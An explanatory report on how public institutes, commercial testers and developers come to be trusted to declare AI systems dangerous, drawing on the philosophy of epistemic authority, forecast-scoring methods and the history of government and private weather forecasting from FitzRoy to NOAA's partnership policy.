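# Public AI safety institutes and commercial evaluators: who is trusted to declare an AI system dangerous

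## What it means to be trusted to declare a danger

On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone, but it disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the flaw behind the order, a possible way around Fable's safeguards, as narrow and its known results as minor.

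Almost nobody who read about this dispute could test the model, so customers, investors and other governments had to decide whom to believe. Who comes to be trusted to call an AI system dangerous or safe, and what happens when government and private testers disagree?

The problem of whom to trust to declare a danger is older than AI. National weather services have issued storm warnings since the 1860s, often in competition with private forecasters, and private bodies have long vouched for hospitals, colleges and bonds. Since 2022, new organisations have tested AI models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. They include METR, a non-profit; Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute; and CAISI, a testing centre in the US Commerce Department that became CAISSI in autumn 2026. Their basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model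 can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold.

### Belief and command

A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia gives the patient a reason to believe something, while a police officer who closes a road gives drivers a reason to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls the first kind of authority theoretical and the second practical. For bodies that judge AI systems, this report calls them epistemic and legal. A person or body has epistemic authority when others take its word as a reason to believe something without checking it themselves. Legal authority is the power to order, license or forbid, and a body can have it even if nobody believes what it says.

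The power to compel people and the ability to convince them can exist separately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state requires only that people conform to its directives, whatever their motive. A company can therefore obey an order to withdraw a product while still believing it is safe. METR cannot forbid anything, so any influence its findings have comes from people believing them.

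In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's commands. His answer, the "normal justification thesis", is that an authority is normally legitimate for you if you would better comply with the reasons that already apply to you by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. On his account, a legitimate directive also pre-empts some of your other reasons, replacing them rather than just being weighed alongside them.

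In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Linda Zagzebski (2014) applies both ideas to belief. On her account, the fact that an authority believes something replaces my other reasons for and against believing it. I am justified in replacing them if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth this way than by working it out myself. In *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, McMyler (2014) quotes Raz making the same point about expert advice, that to benefit from it I must let it "pre-empt my own assessment of the evidence".

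Philosophers dispute whether an authority's judgment should completely replace a person's own reasons. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) calls the view that it should "Hobbesian" and argues that it has problematic results. Trust in a tester need not go that far. A minister who gives an institute's finding great weight but still asks what its critics think is treating the institute as an authority in the ordinary sense.

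Zagzebski allows a person's mere belief to carry authority. McMyler objects that someone who copies a neighbour's gardening is not obeying the neighbour, who has told nobody to do anything, and that authority over belief also requires telling someone something. If McMyler is right, a public institute that tests a model and keeps the result to itself exercises no authority over what the public believes, however good its tests are.

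### A layperson between two experts

Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) examines how a layperson can choose between two would-be authorities who contradict each other. Goldman distinguishes the objective expert, who has a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to answer new questions from it, from the reputational expert, whom people widely believe to be one. The layperson can see reputations, but much of what the experts say is "esoteric", meaning that the layperson can't tell whether it is true. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might still help: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests, and track record.

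A layperson can learn something from experts' arguments without being able to judge their premises. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns against giving much weight to quick, polished answers, which a well-coached witness can produce without knowing the subject. But if an assessor keeps its evidence secret, as a security agency may have to, the public has no argument to follow.

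Agreement among experts is easy to overrate. In Goldman's example, a thousand slavish followers of a guru add nothing to the evidence of the guru's own belief. A second expert's agreement counts only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a tester raises the alarm over 80 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of safe ones. One alarm multiplies the odds of danger by four, so a layperson who started at a 20 per cent chance of danger should move to 50 per cent. A second alarm, from an equally good tester working independently, should move the layperson to 80 per cent. If the second tester only repeats the first one's verdict, the layperson should stay at 50 per cent. If two laboratories raise the alarm after running the same public test set, the layperson should end up somewhere between 50 and 80 per cent, because both results share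 the test set's faults.

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, since a certifier passes people who have mastered the methods and facts the certifier considers basic. If a whole profession is mistaken, the people it certifies will have learned the same mistake. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes's attack on the mental health professions, where many practitioners had credentials but doubtful expertise.

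An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since companies may prefer to fund work on their more promising drugs, but the gap is still a reason for caution. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, raises a harder case, in which every expert may have an interest, or nobody knows which of them do. He suspects that this is the usual situation, and in AI testing it is hard to think of an assessor with nothing at stake.

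That leaves track record, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence. Laypeople can use it because some claims that only experts can assess now will later be easy for anyone to check. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. A layperson who finds that an expert is repeatedly right about such things can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the expert must know something.

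Comparing forecasts with outcomes works poorly for rare events. If disaster strikes in 2 per cent of cases, a forecaster who always says "no" is right 98 times in 100 without knowing anything about the risk. Meteorologists therefore invented skill scores, which measure how much better forecasts are than a simple rule of that sort. Even ten years of outcomes may do little to show which of two assessors is right. Suppose one puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 2 per cent and the other at 0.2 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe have a probability of about 82 per cent if the first is right and 98 per cent if the second is, so they multiply the odds in favour of the second by only 1.2. Successful precautions make forecasts even harder to check, because once a regulator has withdrawn a model, nobody can observe what it would have done.

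Goldman's case for trusting credentials and agreement among experts also depends on track records, because once laypeople have verified a few experts, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend. Where nobody has a track record, laypeople have no verified experts to start from, so credentials and agreement become weaker evidence. They are left with the experts' arguments and interests, and interests can help them decide whom to doubt but not what is true. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and doubts that assessing the experts can reliably lead a novice to a better justified judgement at all.

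That seems too pessimistic for AI, where some claims are small and checkable. Goldman observes that a layperson can watch a mechanic's repair and see whether the car runs. Similarly, a tester who claims to have found a way past a model's safeguards can demonstrate it in front of witnesses. But a record of correct claims about safeguards is only indirect evidence of good judgement about catastrophes.

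### Who does the judging, and who pays

Goldman's experts are individuals. The judges of AI systems are mostly organisations, of four kinds.

- **State assessors** are government bodies that test and report, such as a weather service or UK AISI. They live on public money. No customer can punish them for an unwelcome finding, but ministers and legislators can.
- **For-profit assessors** are companies that sell forecasts, ratings, audits or tests. It matters who is buying. A shipping line that pays for a forecast wants it to be accurate, while a manufacturer that pays a laboratory to examine its own product would like a pass. Where the organisation being judged chooses and pays its judge, the arrangement is "assessed-party-pays".
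- **Non-profit evaluators** are independent organisations such as METR, which lives mainly on donations. Non-profit status alone does not settle the matter of payment, since a non-profit can also charge the organisations it judges.
- **Developers** test their own models. Their testers draw salaries from the company that wants to sell the model, and they usually know it better than anyone else does.

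Several of these groups may test the same model. Anthropic says that before Fable's launch, the US government, UK AISI, several private outside organisations and its own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. Outsiders who test an unreleased model also need access from the developer, which money does not buy.

These bodies issue different kinds of judgement, which public debate often confuses. Testing produces a result, such as that a model completed 30 of 100 hacking tasks. Certification is a formal statement that a product or system meets a written standard, so it is only as meaningful as that standard. Accreditation is a formal finding that an assessor or institution, such as a hospital or college in the United States, is competent or meets set standards. One body may therefore accredit the laboratory that tests or certifies another organization's product.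 A licence is permission that only a body with legal authority, its own or delegated, can grant or refuse, and going ahead without a required licence breaks the law. A test result, certificate or accreditation has no such force unless a law or contract attaches a consequence to it.

### Three things to disagree about

Suppose a state institute reports that a model completed 30 of 100 hacking tasks, and a private laboratory reports 60. They disagree about the measurement, and if they cooperate, they may find the cause by comparing prompts, computing budgets and numbers of attempts.

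Now suppose the institute and the laboratory both get 30. The institute may think that a model with this score would help a real attacker, while the laboratory may think the tasks are too artificial to show that, because nobody was defending the network. They would disagree about what the score implies, and running the same test again would not resolve that.

They might also agree on the score and the chance of serious harm, but disagree about whether that chance justifies taking the model off the market. People rarely notice this disagreement over acceptable risk because it looks so much like a dispute about facts. A rule from weather forecasting makes it easier to see.

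The rule comes from the cost-loss model, whose history *Predictability and economic value* takes back to a 1922 work by Ångström. Let *C* be the cost of a precaution, *L* the loss it would avoid, and *p* the probability of the harmful event. Taking the precaution costs *C* whatever happens. Doing nothing costs *L* if the event occurs and nothing otherwise, which averages out at *p* × *L*. The precaution is therefore worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or, dividing both sides by *L*, when

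*p* > *C* / *L*.

In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. The user of the forecast should take the precaution whenever the forecast probability is above 10 per cent.

In a hypothetical case, a regulator and a company both estimate a 2 per cent chance that a model will cause a loss of $1 billion. Withdrawing the model would prevent the loss, but it would cost the regulator $5 million in staff time and complaints, and the company $50 million in sales.

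| | Cost of withdrawal | Expected loss if the model stays | Threshold for acting | Decision at 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 5 | 20 | 0.5 per cent | Withdraw |
| Company | 50 | 20 | 5 per cent | Keep online |

Neither party is lying or has misread the evidence. Better testing would make them agree only if it moved their shared estimate above 5 per cent or below 0.5 per cent. An outsider who sees one party call the model too dangerous and the other call it safe enough may well conclude that one of them is incompetent.

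The thresholds depend on whose losses each party counts. If the regulator added the company's 50 to its own 5, its threshold would rise to 5.5 per cent and it would leave the model alone. The company's threshold assumes that it cares about the whole loss of 1,000. If it counted only the 400 it expected to bear itself, and not the rest, which would fall on strangers, it would not act until the chance reached 12.5 per cent. The rule also minimises the average loss over many decisions, whereas many people would want to act sooner against a disaster that could happen only once and might be irrecoverable.

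A warning, unlike an order, works only on people who heed it. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, include a compliance rate *q*, the probability that a warning leads to action. The expected saving from a warning is then *q* × (*p* × *L* − *C*). With the regulator's figures, it is 15 if everyone complies and 7.5 if half do. As long as *q* stays fixed, the threshold for warning does not change. But if false alarms make people less likely to heed later warnings, the warner has reason to wait for a higher probability. A regulator that correctly acts on 2 per cent risks will, in 49 cases out of 50, have acted against a harm that would not have happened. If it has legal authority, it can still enforce its next order, while an evaluator that can only publish needs people to believe each new warning.

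## State forecasters, their rivals and the first forecast scores, 1861 to 1950

On 6 February 1861 Admiral Robert FitzRoy telegraphed Britain's first official storm warnings to the coast. He had no power to keep ships in harbour, so the warnings could work only if sailors believed them. *The history of the British Meteorological Office to 1905* (Burton, 1989) repeats FitzRoy's account that a fleet at Shields, in north-east England, ignored this first warning and the storm wrecked many of its ships.

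FitzRoy had run the Meteorological Department of the Board of Trade, the ministry for commerce and shipping, since 1854. The department was set up to collect weather observations from ships. According to the BBC's *The birth of the weather forecast*, he gained the authority to issue warnings after the ship *Royal Charter* sank off Anglesey in 1859. When he expected a gale, his office telegraphed the ports at risk, where people hoisted cones and drums to show the wind's likely strength and rough direction. In August 1861 he also began sending daily forecasts to newspapers, which seems to have gone beyond his instructions.

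Burton finds that seafaring men overwhelmingly told the department they valued the warnings. According to FitzRoy, some shipowners did not, because they lost revenue when captains saw the signal and stayed in port. Storms threatened the crew's lives as well as the owner's money, so crews and owners had good reason to want different thresholds for a warning. FitzRoy also had commercial rivals. In 1863 the meteorologist James Glaisher and others tried unsuccessfully to launch a company that would sell a daily paper of weather maps. FitzRoy thought such men resented a department that gave its information away. Scientists such as Francis Galton, later famous for his work in statistics, objected to the forecasting method itself.

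### The inquiry and the suspension

FitzRoy killed himself in April 1865, after years of overwork, money trouble and depression. The Board of Trade set up an inquiry into his department, which Galton led and which reported a year later. Hansard's *Storm Warnings Resolution* records a minister reading the inquiry's conclusions to the House of Commons in July 1867. The inquiry recommended ending the daily forecasts but described storm warnings as "far too important, too popular, and too full of promise" to let die. It wanted someone to define the principles behind the warnings and test them, though it added that if money ran short, the government should postpone the warnings before postponing the new observations. *Robert FitzRoy*, a short history by the Met Office, the department's modern successor, says the inquiry recommended ending all forecasting, which is wrong about the storm warnings.

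MPs disagreed about how accurate the warnings had been. Colonel William Sykes, the MP for Aberdeen, cited the inquiry's finding that, over three years, 75 per cent of warnings correctly predicted a storm and 38 per cent correctly predicted the wind's direction. Stephen Cave, answering for the Board of Trade, replied that a warning had counted as a success if a gale followed within two or three days. He also reminded the House that earlier critics there had said the warnings were wrong twice as often as they were right.

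FitzRoy's scores depended heavily on what counted as one warning. In its appendices, the inquiry scored every coastal station separately. Nine stations covered one stretch of the north-east coast, so if FitzRoy warned that stretch and only one station recorded a gale, he got one success and eight failures, or 11 per cent. Burton points out that forecasters today would treat the whole stretch as one sea area and score the same warning as 100 per cent correct. When he scored three days in 1863 both ways, he got 84 correct out of 193 by station, or 44 per cent, and 28 out of 37 by area, or 76 per cent. For December 1863, the figures are 61 and 90 per cent.

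The area count overstates FitzRoy's accuracy a little. A captain who stayed in Whitby because of a gale that reached only Berwick still lost a day's sailing. The three-day window also raised his score, since some warnings must have been counted as correct because of a gale other than the one forecast. On the other hand, the observers were on land, where winds are usually weaker than at sea.

Galton made a different mistake with FitzRoy's forecasting rules. He supposed that a forecast relied on three of them, each right 80 per cent of the time, and multiplied 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 to get about 0.51, barely better than a coin toss. That would be correct if a forecast succeeded only when all three rules held. But as Burton notes, the rules may have been related, so that several indications together made a forecast more likely to succeed. If three independent signs all point to a storm, and each is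 right 80 per cent of the time whether or not a storm is coming, the odds of a storm rise from even to 64 to one.

The government then asked the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific academy, to choose a committee to take over the department's work. The Society agreed but refused to let a scientific body issue warnings based on experience rather than theory. The Treasury said it would need a very strong case before paying for them. On 7 December 1866, with eight days' notice, the Board of Trade stopped the warnings. Thomas Babington, FitzRoy's former deputy, who had been running the department, resigned the same day, probably in protest.

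Many people had come to rely on the warnings, and after the suspension Parliament received 28 petitions with 1,744 signatures asking for their return. Joseph Baxendell, a secretary of the Manchester Literary and Philosophical Society, argued that people often relied on rules they could not fully explain, such as those for correcting compasses in iron ships. He said a predictive science advances best by continually comparing its predictions with what happens. Cave told the Commons that the warnings were like people whose good qualities nobody notices until they are dead. He asked, "Who shall decide when doctors disagree?" and said his ministry had to respect the opinions of scientific men.

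The petitioners were relying on track record and the Royal Society on the quality of the argument, two of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, and both had a point. Thomas Milner Gibson, the minister responsible when FitzRoy died, said that FitzRoy had made many successful prophecies but that nobody had established whether he used a system others could follow. If he had not, his record was no evidence that his successors would forecast well.

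After a large deputation called on the President of the Board of Trade on 31 May 1867, the committee learned that it would lose its grant unless it took on storm warnings. It complied slowly. From 28 December 1867 it telegraphed ports about storms already blowing elsewhere, but a sailor who saw the drum had to read the message at the telegraph office and work out for himself whether the storm was heading his way. Full warnings returned only in March 1874, and public daily forecasts in April 1879. Robert Scott, who ran the office throughout, wrote in 1887 that its forecasting principles were mainly the ones FitzRoy had devised. Sailors had believed in those principles for years, and a committee of eminent scientists was now willing to endorse them.

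### The Weather Bureau and the prophets

The US Army's Signal Service ran the national weather service from 1870. According to NOAA, which oversees the service today, the work passed to a civilian Weather Bureau in the Department of Agriculture on 1 July 1891. Pietruska's *A Tornado is Coming!* describes how the new Bureau wanted to be the country's only authoritative forecaster. The Bureau competed with almanacs and with "weather prophets", who sold predictions for the next month, season or year.

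An 1894 Act of Congress made counterfeiting a weather forecast a crime, punishable by a $500 fine or ninety days in prison. The law, which History News Network quotes in its modern form, covers people who pass off their own forecasts as the government's. It could not stop prophets from selling predictions under their own names, so the Bureau had to rely on persuasion against them. UGA Extension recounts that in the winter of 1903–04 one of the Bureau's regional directors urged people to abandon the "charlatans".

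Willis Moore, the Bureau's chief from 1895 to 1913, led the campaign. In March 1904, after learning of Alton Elmer, who ran the Weather Forecast Company in St Paul, Minnesota, Moore admitted, "I am at a loss to know how to defend the public." The Bureau did not yet regularly forecast beyond 48 hours, so Elmer sold three-day and monthly forecasts to farmers, railways and newspapers, and claimed to be right more often than the government. The *St. Paul Dispatch* called his predictions its most popular feature (Pietruska 2018).

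In July 1904 the Bureau's journal, the *Monthly Weather Review*, listed Elmer among "fake forecasters". Cleveland Abbe, the government's head meteorologist, then apologised to him. Elmer had been making his newspaper forecasts from the Bureau's morning weather map, and Abbe called him "an honest long-range forecaster" who had sometimes given in to temptation. Elmer replied that long-range forecasting was "humbuggery", that editors had pressed him for sensational predictions, and that he had started the company only because he was too old to join the Bureau.

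If Elmer and the Bureau both forecast rain, a farmer had little more reason to expect it than if only one of them had, because both used the same map. Elmer's claim to a better record was also hard to check. The prophets won praise each time they were right and the Bureau was wrong, which is a poor measure of overall accuracy. The Bureau had publicly called a man a fake and then had to retract the accusation.

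The Bureau never got rid of the demand for long forecasts. In a paper for the American Historical Association's *Past Futurework*, Pietruska argues that the prophets the Department of Agriculture had tried to discredit partly shaped its own forecasting methods. *Propheteering*, Pietruska's 2009 dissertation and the basis for the book *Looking Forward*, finds that Americans wanted forecasts even as they dismissed them, and gradually came to accept that some uncertainty would remain. That acceptance may have helped honest forecasters more than any law against counterfeit forecasts, since people who expect some errors have less reason to abandon a forecaster after one.

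### Galveston, 1900

The Bureau also treated some serious scientists as rivals. The Jesuit observatory at Belén, in Havana, had decades of experience with hurricanes. According to HistoryNet, Father Benito Viñes had learned there how to tell a distant hurricane's direction from signs in the sky, and had built a telegraph network of observers across the Caribbean.

Moore banned Cuban weather telegrams and stopped even his own Havana office from sending storm reports directly to New Orleans, according to Erik Larson's book *Isaac's Storm*, quoted in Econlib's *Lessons from Isaac's Storm*. On 28 August 1900 he asked the telegraph company Western Union for help, complaining that independent observatories in Cuba were issuing hurricane warnings "to the detriment of commerce and the embarrassment of the Government service".

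Within days a hurricane passed Cuba. The Cuban forecasters concluded that it was heading into the Gulf of Mexico, while the Bureau expected it to cross Florida and move towards New England. The hurricane scientist Kerry Emanuel told the journalist Becky Little that the Bureau was "just way off target". On 8 September the storm struck Galveston, Texas, and killed thousands of people.

The ban may not have caused those deaths, since a message from Havana might not have persuaded everyone to leave the island. Origins' *Galveston 1900* notes that people did not yet understand the danger of storm surge, the mass of seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore. Many residents thought Galveston was immune to hurricanes, and the Bureau's local chief, Isaac Cline, had told them so. But the ban did make it harder for Texans to learn that two experienced forecasters disagreed. Belén's opinion would have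 been useful because it came from a different network and method.

Moore kept his post for another 13 years after the disaster, and the Bureau was still willing to police other forecasters, including Elmer. An official forecaster could evidently keep its standing with the government after a terrible mistake, at least when the public had no easy way to compare its forecasts with a rival's.

### How to score a tornado forecast

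Comparing forecasters fairly requires a fair score, and the search for one began in 1884 with tornado forecasts. John Finley of the Army Signal Corps divided the central and eastern United States into 18 districts. From March to May, usually twice a day, he predicted whether conditions in each district would favour a tornado. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reports the combined results.

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado | Total |
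|---|---|---|---|
| **Finley forecast a tornado** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **Finley forecast none** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley counted correct forecasts of both "tornado" and "no tornado", so he was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6 per cent. Two months later the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert pointed out that someone who always said "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2 per cent. That person would have lost Finley's 28 hits but avoided his 72 false alarms, a net gain of 44 correct forecasts.

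Gilbert's remedy was to leave out the 2,680 easy cases in which Finley forecast no tornado and none came. That leaves 28 hits, 72 false alarms and 23 misses, a total of 123 occasions when a tornado was either forecast or seen. Gilbert's ratio is the share of these that were hits:

28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 28 / 123 = 0.23.

Someone who always says "no" now scores zero. Gilbert saw that a forecaster could still get a few hits by luck. If Finley had issued his 100 alarms at random, he could have expected about 1.8 of them (100 × 51 / 2,803) to coincide with a tornado. Subtracting 1.8 from the top and bottom of the fraction lowers the score slightly, to 0.216.

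The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce published another answer that November. Imagine a forecaster who has perfect knowledge on a fraction *i* of occasions and guesses on the rest, calling "tornado" in a fraction *g* of those guesses. When a tornado is coming, this forecaster gives the alarm with frequency *i* + (1 − *i*)*g*. When none is coming, only the guesses can produce an alarm, with frequency (1 − *i*)*g*. Subtracting the second frequency from the first removes the guesswork and leaves *i*. For Finley, that is

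28 / 51 − 72 / 2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.52.

He did as well as someone with perfect foresight 52 per cent of the time who guessed on the other 48.

The two scores reward different behaviour. Suppose a more nervous forecaster had raised 500 alarms in the same three months, 455 of them false, and predicted 45 of the 51 tornadoes.

| | Per cent right | Gilbert's ratio | Peirce's score |
|---|---|---|---|
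| Always "no tornado" | 98.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Finley | 96.6 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Nervous forecaster (hypothetical) | 83.6 | 0.09 | 0.72 |

Finley scores well above the nervous forecaster on Gilbert's ratio but lower on Peirce's score. Peirce's score rises by 1/51 for each extra hit and falls by 1/2,752 for each extra false alarm, so one hit offsets about 54 false alarms. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a guide to the same data, notes that for rare events Peirce's score is close to the share of events that the forecaster predicted.

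A forecaster who wants a good score will adjust his forecasts to the scoring rule. To raise the percentage of correct forecasts, Finley should have called a tornado only when he thought the chance was above 50 per cent. Given his actual results, one more alarm would improve Gilbert's ratio if the chance was above roughly 18 per cent, and Peirce's score if it was above roughly 2 per cent. These are thresholds for acting, like those in the cost-loss rule. Whoever picks the score therefore decides how many false alarms to accept for each tornado correctly forecast. Peirce seems to have seen this, since his paper also gave a formula for the average profit from a prediction.

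Other critics soon found the problem that had hurt FitzRoy. A writer named Curtis applied Gilbert's ratio to Finley's forecasts for June 1885 and got 0.21. Also counting neighbouring districts raised the score to 0.40. Finley had warned that his roughly 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the territory, so some of his false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported.

Finley's forecasts still showed some skill under all the corrected scores, and Curtis thought they would be good enough to publish if the areas were better drawn. But after the argument, forecasters could no longer expect to impress informed readers by quoting the percentage of forecasts they got right.

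### The word "tornado"

The army stopped the forecasts in 1887 anyway. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, General William Hazen ended them because he believed a prediction would eventually do more harm than the tornado. Forecast scores could not settle that objection, because it concerned how people would react to a forecast. The objection had some basis. Tornadoes followed 28 of Finley's 100 alarms, but even a correct alarm would frighten many people who were in no danger, because each district was large and a tornado's path is narrow.

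The Weather Bureau remained cautious about forecasting tornadoes for decades. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Forecasters Were Once Banned From Using the Word "Tornado"* reports that, at various times until 1950, the Bureau either banned its forecasters from using the word or strongly discouraged it. This protected the Bureau from false alarms, but it also left no public record of tornado forecasts that anyone could use to judge whether the Bureau had learned to make them.

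On the evening of 20 March 1948, Captain Robert Miller was on duty at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma. He had forecast gusts of up to 35 miles an hour and no thunderstorms, according to the base's *Tinker Airmen first to predict tornadoes*. A tornado then crossed the runways, destroyed 117 aircraft and did more than $10 million of damage. Fox 26 Houston's *America's first-ever tornado forecast issued 75 years ago* reports that a board of officers examined the failure and decided that the storm "was not forecastable given the present state of the art".

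The base's commanding general nevertheless told the forecasters that the base must not be hit again without a forecast. Miller and Major Ernest Fawbush reviewed earlier studies of tornado weather and found that the pattern of 20 March resembled the patterns in those studies. Five days later the weather map looked much the same, and the general asked whether they were going to forecast a tornado. They hesitated, knowing that a forecast could get them laughed out of the Air Force, according to AlabamaWX's *The First Tornado Forecast*. The general pressed them, and they issued the forecast at 2:50 that afternoon. When the storms passed a nearby airport with only modest gusts, Miller went home disgusted. A destructive tornado did strike Tinker, but when Miller heard about it on the radio, he assumed that the announcer meant the one from the week before.

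The second tornado destroyed 35 aircraft and killed nobody. Miller and Fawbush had made one forecast, and it came true with a good deal of luck. Even a forecaster who read the map perfectly could not expect the tornado to cross one particular airfield, and if it had passed ten miles away, their forecast would have been a false alarm. But people did not need to know any meteorology to understand the forecasters' success, and when the story got out, civilians wanted forecasts of their own.

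Atlas Obscura's *Until 1950, U.S. Weathermen Were Forbidden From Talking About Tornados* quotes a 1950 internal memo in which the chief of the Weather Bureau told his staff that a forecaster "may at his discretion mention tornadoes in the forecast or warning". Two years later the Bureau set up a special unit in response to public demand. The unit's first tornado forecast, on 17 March 1952, was for east Texas, southern Arkansas and Louisiana, but the tornadoes came in north-central Texas. The unit issued its next forecast four days later.

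## Private weather companies and the control of public warnings, 1946 to 2026

After the Second World War, many military meteorologists came home wanting to earn a living from meteorology. They were far better trained than the almanac prophets who had been the Weather Bureau's earlier rivals. *Public-Private Provision of Weather and Climate Services* (Pielke, 2003) traces how the Bureau tried to share the field with them. In March 1948 the Bureau warned its offices against implying that it had "exclusive rights" in meteorology. It advised that a request should probably go to a private meteorologist if it resembled work for a private engineer or lawyer. Two weeks later the American Meteorological Society (AMS), the main professional body, brought the Bureau's chief and the consultants together to agree on six points, including that the Bureau would refer businesses wanting special advice to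 consulting firms. The Bureau never made the agreement formal policy. A government advisory committee recommended in 1953 that it do so, but six of the committee's eight members worked in the private sector.

Under this division, the state would forecast for everybody and companies would forecast for particular customers. A railway that bought forecasts could compare them with the weather and drop a bad forecaster. This check works well for forecasts of the next day's snow but much less well for forecasts of the next year's.

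### Irving Krick's long forecasts

Irving Krick sold forecasts that customers could hardly check. He had set up the meteorology department at the California Institute of Technology and, in the 1930s, one of the first private forecasting firms. The film industry was an early client, and he chose the night for filming the burning of Atlanta in *Gone with the Wind*. Time's *Prophets for Profit* reported that in 1957 he served 200 companies and 260 radio stations and insisted that forecasters could predict daily weather several years ahead.

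Krick forecast the weather by searching decades of old weather maps for situations like the present one and assuming that the weather would develop as it had before. In June 1944 he was one of the forecasters advising General Eisenhower on when to land in Normandy. According to *Obituary* (Burroughs, 1996), Krick's forecasts were more detailed and more confident than the British ones, but the evidence at the time was that they did less well. The Americans expected better conditions than the British did for 5 to 7 June. Then a deep low moved towards Scotland, unlike anything in the previous 40 years of maps, and Eisenhower postponed the invasion by a day.

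Krick later claimed credit for the successful D-Day forecast. His other famous success was predicting, 17 days ahead, that the sun would shine on Eisenhower's inauguration in January 1957, when the Weather Bureau refused to forecast more than five days ahead. The sun came out as Eisenhower stepped onto the stand. But if the sun shone at noon on four January days in ten, someone who always predicted sunshine would be right just as often. To tell skill from luck, a client would have needed all of Krick's 17-day forecasts, including those that magazines did not report.

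Most of the profession did not believe Krick. The Los Angeles Times' *Irving P. Krick; Pioneering Meteorologist, Rainmaker* (1996) noted that the National Weather Service (the Weather Bureau until 1970) and most of the roughly 100 consulting companies doubted that reliable long-range forecasts were possible. The companies' doubts are better evidence than the government's, because a consultant who believed in Krick's method could have made money by copying it, while a government forecaster might have resented a successful rival. From 1957 the AMS certified consulting meteorologists, which gave customers a credential to look for, but nobody needed it to sell a forecast. Krick's clients eventually included the inaugural committee of every president from Eisenhower to Clinton. Burroughs thinks Krick did the profession some good by pushing more cautious colleagues to attempt a five-day forecast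 in 1944.

### AccuWeather and the promise not to compete

Joel Myers started AccuWeather in 1962 with one customer, who paid $50 a month. His brother Barry Myers told a Senate subcommittee in *Formal Testimony of Barry Lee Myers* (2013) that Joel had made perhaps 10,000 telephone calls to win the first dozen or so customers. He said government employees sometimes called potential customers and offered them a free service. He estimated that the government supplied about 95 per cent of the weather information reaching the public in 1962, and that companies supplied about 95 per cent by 2013.

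Those percentages cover only the delivery of weather information, not the observation and modeling behind it. AccuWeather counts NOAA's data among its 190 sources, and wants the government to keep running the country's observing network and developing the best computer models it can.

In 1991 the National Weather Service and the White House budget office tried to settle the roles of the service and private weather companies. In its *1991 Policy Statement on the Weather Service/Private Sector Roles* (1991), the service named itself the single "official" voice for warnings of life-threatening weather and promised not to compete with companies in services they provided or could provide, unless a law required otherwise.

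Because companies could provide almost any forecast, some concluded that the service should stop giving the public anything they could sell. According to the National Research Council's *Fair Weather* (2003), the service thought it had agreed only to refuse custom work, such as a forecast for one ski resort. Pielke adds that the policy contained no procedure for settling disputes and that each side saw what it wanted in it. The Commerce Department (1995) transferred some tailored services to companies, including farm forecasts, saving an estimated $3.3 million. But when a trade association tried in the late 1990s to write the promise into law, the service objected and the attempt failed.

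The National Academies' *Private Sector Comments* prints the grievances that companies sent to the *Fair Weather* committee beside the government's replies. One firm said it had failed to sell forecasts to an Idaho power company because a government meteorologist supplied a tailored one free every morning. NOAA replied that the power company had only used standard products open to anyone. Another firm asked why the National Weather Service needed to forecast seven or 14 days ahead, and whether it would go on to 28 days and expect companies to sell the 29th. NOAA answered that it had to forecast as far ahead as scientists had shown some skill. Under that rule, every advance in forecasting adds to what the government gives away, so companies had reason to fear research that they also depended on.

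### "Fair Weather" and the Santorum bill

The National Academies' *Fair Weather* proposed replacing fixed roles for government and companies with a procedure for deciding each case, and setting up an independent advisory committee. Its recommendations chapter, "Improving the Effectiveness of the Weather Enterprise," argues that being able to do a job is a poor test of who should do it. Companies can do much of what the government rightly does, but often choose not to because other work pays better. The weather service also could not limit itself to warnings, since it has to forecast the weather to know when to warn, and taxpayers have already paid for those forecasts.

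NOAA adopted the main idea in December 2004, after reading 1,473 public comments. Its *Policy on Partnerships in the Provision of Environmental Information* dropped the agency's earlier promise not to compete and committed it to consulting everyone affected before it starts or ends an important service, except where public safety or national security prevents this.

The industry's case was about incentives. In Route Fifty's *New NOAA information policy stirs debate* (2004), John Toohey-Morales, president of a council of industrial meteorologists, said that companies had invested millions in new ways to present the weather and asked why they would continue if they had to compete with a free service. Ari Schwartz, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, made the consumer's case in Route Fifty's *NOAA updates policy on weather info dissemination* (2004): "The public should not have to pay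 twice for weather information." When NOAA proposed wording in 2005 to reassure companies, 119 of the 139 people and groups who commented opposed restricting or privatising its services. The companies had plainly failed to persuade most commenters, though people who write to agencies are not a random sample of the public.

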